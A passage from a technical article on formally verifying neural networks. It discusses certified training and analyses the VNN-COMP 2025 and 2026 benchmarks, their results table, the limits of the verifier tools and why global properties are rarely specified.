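In practice both V and the controller can be networks, and the search follows gradients through thousands of states at once. The verifier is slower, so it makes sense to run it once the search stops finding violations. If the verifier returns a real counterexample, training continues with that state. If it returns "unknown" on some box, the property may be true but too hard to prove. The developer can then add the verifier's upper bound on V(next(x)) − V(x) over that box to the loss, as in certified training.

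The quadrotor proofs by Zhou and colleagues covered only a thin shell of states around the region. If V falls on the shell, the state of a continuously moving system cannot cross it outwards. To prove that the drone also reaches its target, V has to fall throughout the interior.

### Does this solve the problem?

Training a network to make a property provable sometimes works, if the developer knows before training which property matters. On MNIST, the standard accuracy of AD-CERT's certified network was within 0.6 percentage points of its teacher's. On CIFAR-10, it was 9.5 points lower when the network was trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and almost 20 points lower for changes of up to 8/255, so a user who needs the more accurate classifier has to do without the proof.

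The developer also has to choose the property before training, because a network trained for one guarantee may help little with another. Leino and colleagues' MNIST guarantee covers a Euclidean distance of 1.58. Shifting all 784 pixels by the same amount gives a distance 28 times that shift, so the guarantee covers such shifts only up to 0.056 per pixel. A Lipschitz constant also proves little about the size of an output. The function max(x₁, x₂) is 0.5 at the centre of the unit square, and the corners are 0.71 away. Even the true constant of 1 therefore gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21, which is too weak to prove that the output is at most 1.1.

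None of these methods proves anything about a network already in use. Its owner could train a provable replacement with the old network as the teacher, but the replacement may behave differently. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 student to copy its teacher's outputs on unaltered images only. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on such images (89.9% against 88.7%) but much less accurate under attack (30.7% against 72.4%).

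## Which properties are posed and proved in practice?

VNN-COMP is the best public sample of the claims that people want to prove about existing networks. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries with a time limit per query. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

### How the competition chooses its queries

The 2025 contest had 16 benchmarks in a regular track and nine in an extended track, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The time limits for a benchmark's queries could total at most six hours. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the tool teams voted for it, and the extended track if fewer than half but at least one did. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT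 and PyRAT.

The organisers introduced the two tracks in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 regular and eight extended benchmarks. Every benchmark has received at least one vote each year since, so the votes determine each benchmark's track but have never excluded one from scoring.

The 2026 contest kept these rules and grew to 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, with 3,618 queries in total. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 extended track moved to the regular track. The organisers do not seem to have applied the six-hour cap strictly, because Ladner and colleagues list total time limits of 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for the power-grid benchmark. The average time limit per query ranged from 20 seconds to an hour across benchmarks.

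VNN-LIB 2.0 was in use in 2026, but only four extended benchmarks required it. Each had 50 queries, and together they made up 5.5% of all queries. Fewer than half of the teams had voted for any of these four.

### What do the 2026 queries claim?

The table classifies 22 of the 30 benchmarks. It omits three that test the verifiers themselves and five that Ladner and colleagues list without a description. It includes the two relational benchmarks, which they also do not describe, because the names indicate what these compare. The results are from α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks, and percentages are rounded.

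| Type | Benchmark | Inputs | Region of one query | Queries | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large region | cersyve (safety certificates) | 2–6 | Whole bounded state space | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Large region | TLL (random test networks) | 2 | Whole input square | 32 | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Large region | ACAS Xu | 5 | Part of the state space | 186 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
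| Large region | lsnc (stability) | 6 | Ring of states around the target | 80 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Large region | LinearizeNN (taxiing) | 4 | One cell of the state space | 60 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Relational | Monotonic ACAS Xu | 5 per run | Not described | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Relational | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 5 per run | Not described | 50 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Mixed | nn4sys (computer systems) | 1–308 | Intervals of inputs | 194 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
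| Mixed | Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | Box around one recording, or given input ranges | 62 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Local | safeNLP (chatbot questions) | 30 | Box around rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Local | ml4acopf (power grids) | 22–402 | Box around one pattern of demand | 69 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Local | cGAN (generated images) | 5 | Small range of each input | 21 | 38% | 57% | 5% |
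| Local | Distribution shift | 792 | Similar distortions of one image | 72 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Local | MetaRoom | 5,376 | Box around a camera movement of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 100 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Local | CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Small box around one image | 200 | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| Local | Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | Small box around one image | 200 | 70% | 19% | 12% |
| Local | Vision transformers | 3,072 | 0.8% of each pixel's range | 200 | 62% | 0% | 39% |
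| Local | Certified training | 3,072 or more | 0.8–6.3% of each pixel's range | 60 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Local | CORA | 784 or 3,072 | Small set around one image | 180 | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Local | Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | Pixel shifts of up to 1–15 units | 45 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Local | VGGNet16 | 150,528 | Shifts of one pixel, several or all | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Local | YOLO (object detection) | 8,112 | Small box around one image | 72 | 92% | 0% | 8% |

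In the table, only cersyve and TLL have queries that cover a whole input domain. Of their 44 queries, 32 concern networks whose weights the proposer generated at random, which leaves 12 that cover every state of an application. One reason the cersyve proposers give for their benchmark is that most others cover only small disturbances around data points or part of a state space.

α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 regular queries without a correct answer. All but three of them concern small changes to single images. It solved all 370 queries in the five large-region benchmarks, which may seem surprising after so much evidence that bounds loosen on large regions. But these networks have between two and six inputs, so splitting can make up for loose bounds.

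Many of these proofs depend on splitting. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved none of the six true cersyve properties, 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties and 14 of the 59 true LinearizeNN properties. α,β-CROWN proved each of the six cersyve properties in less than three seconds.

Splitting also has to be fast. The network in lsnc has only 275 parameters, and ReLU is its only activation function. The time limit was just under half a minute per query. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved all 68 true properties, but no other tool proved any.

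### Rejected queries and time-outs

A tool scores zero on a query it cannot read, the same as for a time-out or an "unknown". The organisers also leave a tool out of a benchmark's table if it timed out on every query. So one cannot tell from the scores alone how often tools rejected queries, though other evidence makes some cases clear.

α,β-CROWN solved at least some queries in every benchmark, so it could read each benchmark's networks and constraints. Its remaining failures are therefore more likely to come from loose bounds, time or memory than from the format. The same reasoning applies to PyRAT and NNV on lsnc. They found eight and nine counterexamples there, so they could read the queries, but they proved nothing.

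Some developers state their tools' limits. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs, whatever the property. Agate could not run operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing.

The benchmarks that required VNN-LIB 2.0 had the least support. Of the 13 tools, five solved queries about adaptive cruise control, five about monotonicity, four about comparisons between two networks, and two about a network called "smart turn multimodal". The n2v team says it entered every benchmark, but its tool has results in only the first of these four. Its absence from the other three tables suggests that it timed out, but the tables don't include a reason, and it may have failed to read those queries. NNV's team lists none of the four among its benchmarks, yet the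 tables show 69 solved queries for NNV across two of them.

α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, handled the new grammar and solved all 200 of these queries, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. It proved 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 120. All 50 monotonicity claims were false, so their results don't show how hard a true one would be to prove.

The competition included relational claims before version 2.0. Its nn4sys benchmark includes monotonicity claims, and α,β-CROWN proved every query in it. The proposers must have put the comparison inside the network file to fit version 1.0.

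### How much do the solved rates say?

The people who propose benchmarks often know what their own tools can do. Of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, 13 have a proposer who also entered a tool in 2026, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven. On lsnc, one of those seven, only that team's tool and Vibecheck could prove anything. A proposer has little reason to submit queries that every tool will fail, because such queries cannot separate good tools from bad ones.

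The competition's time limits exclude harder claims. The lsnc benchmark concerns a simplified quadrotor, and α,β-CROWN decided each of its queries in less than half a minute. The quadrotor proofs by Zhou and colleagues took 22 and 29 hours, several times the six-hour budget for a whole benchmark. Competition results therefore cannot show how many such properties are true but would take too long to prove.

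Some proposers deliberately make their benchmarks harder. For the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out. Kaulen then chose 60 for the competition, with equal numbers from each network and 30% from the properties that had timed out. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN left 37% unsolved. The networks and the kind of property were the same, so most of the difference between 5% and 37% comes from which properties Kaulen chose.

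The Relusplitter benchmark tests verifiers by making existing queries harder without changing the properties being checked. It rewrites networks to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries, some of which were left in their original form. PyRAT solved 78%, and SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

It is harder to argue that proposers chose easy queries for ACAS Xu, because its ten properties date from 2017. Verification originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within 116 seconds each. This is progress on properties over large regions, although developers have had years to tune their tools to these networks.

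Some of the reported proofs may also be wrong. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties proved, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the queries for which they could find a counterexample, so the organisers could not show that any of ACT's 77 extra proofs was wrong. *SoundnessBench* describes this as a general problem with hard queries that no other verifier can settle. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but elsewhere in the regular track it gave ten results that were incorrect or omitted a counterexample. On the same benchmark in 2024, according to Brix and colleagues, the competition version of Marabou could report a property proved when a counterexample was expected.

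Counterexamples can be uncertain too. While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). In 2026 they gave full points for a counterexample whose output missed the required limit by at most 0.0001, but did not count it against a tool that had proved the property. In the adaptive cruise control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and Vibecheck found 17 violated, so they must have disagreed on at least one. The 2026 rule probably explains why neither lost points.

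### Is the missing piece a specification?

One explanation for the shortage of global properties is that nobody knows how to write them, as with the earlier claim about every image of a stop sign. The clearest example is the safeNLP benchmark, which is based on a European law that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The requirement covers every way of asking the question, but no one has a mathematical description of that set.

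The proposers instead take known questions and generate variations by changing characters or words, or by rephrasing the whole sentence. A language model turns each variation into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. Each query covers the smallest box that contains all the variations of one question, and the property is that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as this kind of question. The benchmark does the same with a second set of sentences, about medical advice.

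A proof for one box doesn't cover a question phrased very differently. The box can also contain points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found may not correspond to anything a person could type. A faster verifier or a richer query language would not solve either problem, because the user would still need to define the right set.

The control benchmarks support the same explanation. A control engineer can describe every relevant state with a few intervals, and the whole-domain queries about real applications appear in these benchmarks. The best tools also finish these queries quickly.

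### Or do tools lack the necessary operators?

The rival explanation is that people can write the properties, but verifiers do not support the operations in the networks or in the systems around them. The strongest evidence is how often proposers change a system before they submit it:

- The motion of a quadrotor involves sines and cosines. For lsnc, the proposers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a proof covers the approximation and not the original equations.
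- A learned database index can use several networks, with the first one choosing which network runs next. The nn4sys proposers found this switch inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained a single larger network.
- The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the proposers replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers, with batch normalisation.

Results on unusual operators are also poor. The traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. Only three tools solved any of the queries on these networks, and none proved a property. This doesn't show that the tools can't prove such properties, because 36 of the 45 were false and the other nine may be too.

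Verifiers may not lack this support for long, however. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved queries in every benchmark, including all four that required VNN-LIB 2.0, and finished second in both tracks. If a small team can add that much support in two months, unsupported operators are less of a barrier than they were when each tool took years to write.

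Missing operators also cannot explain why there are no global properties for the image classifiers. A global query about the CIFAR-100 networks would use the same model files, and therefore the same operators, as the local queries. α,β-CROWN already reads those files and proves local properties of the networks. A global property would need a definition of which images belong to each class, and that definition is missing.

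Neither explanation is enough for global robustness. VNN-LIB 2.0 can state the property, which needs the same operators as the local queries. But VHAGaR needed up to three hours per search on small MNIST networks, half the time the competition allows for a whole benchmark.
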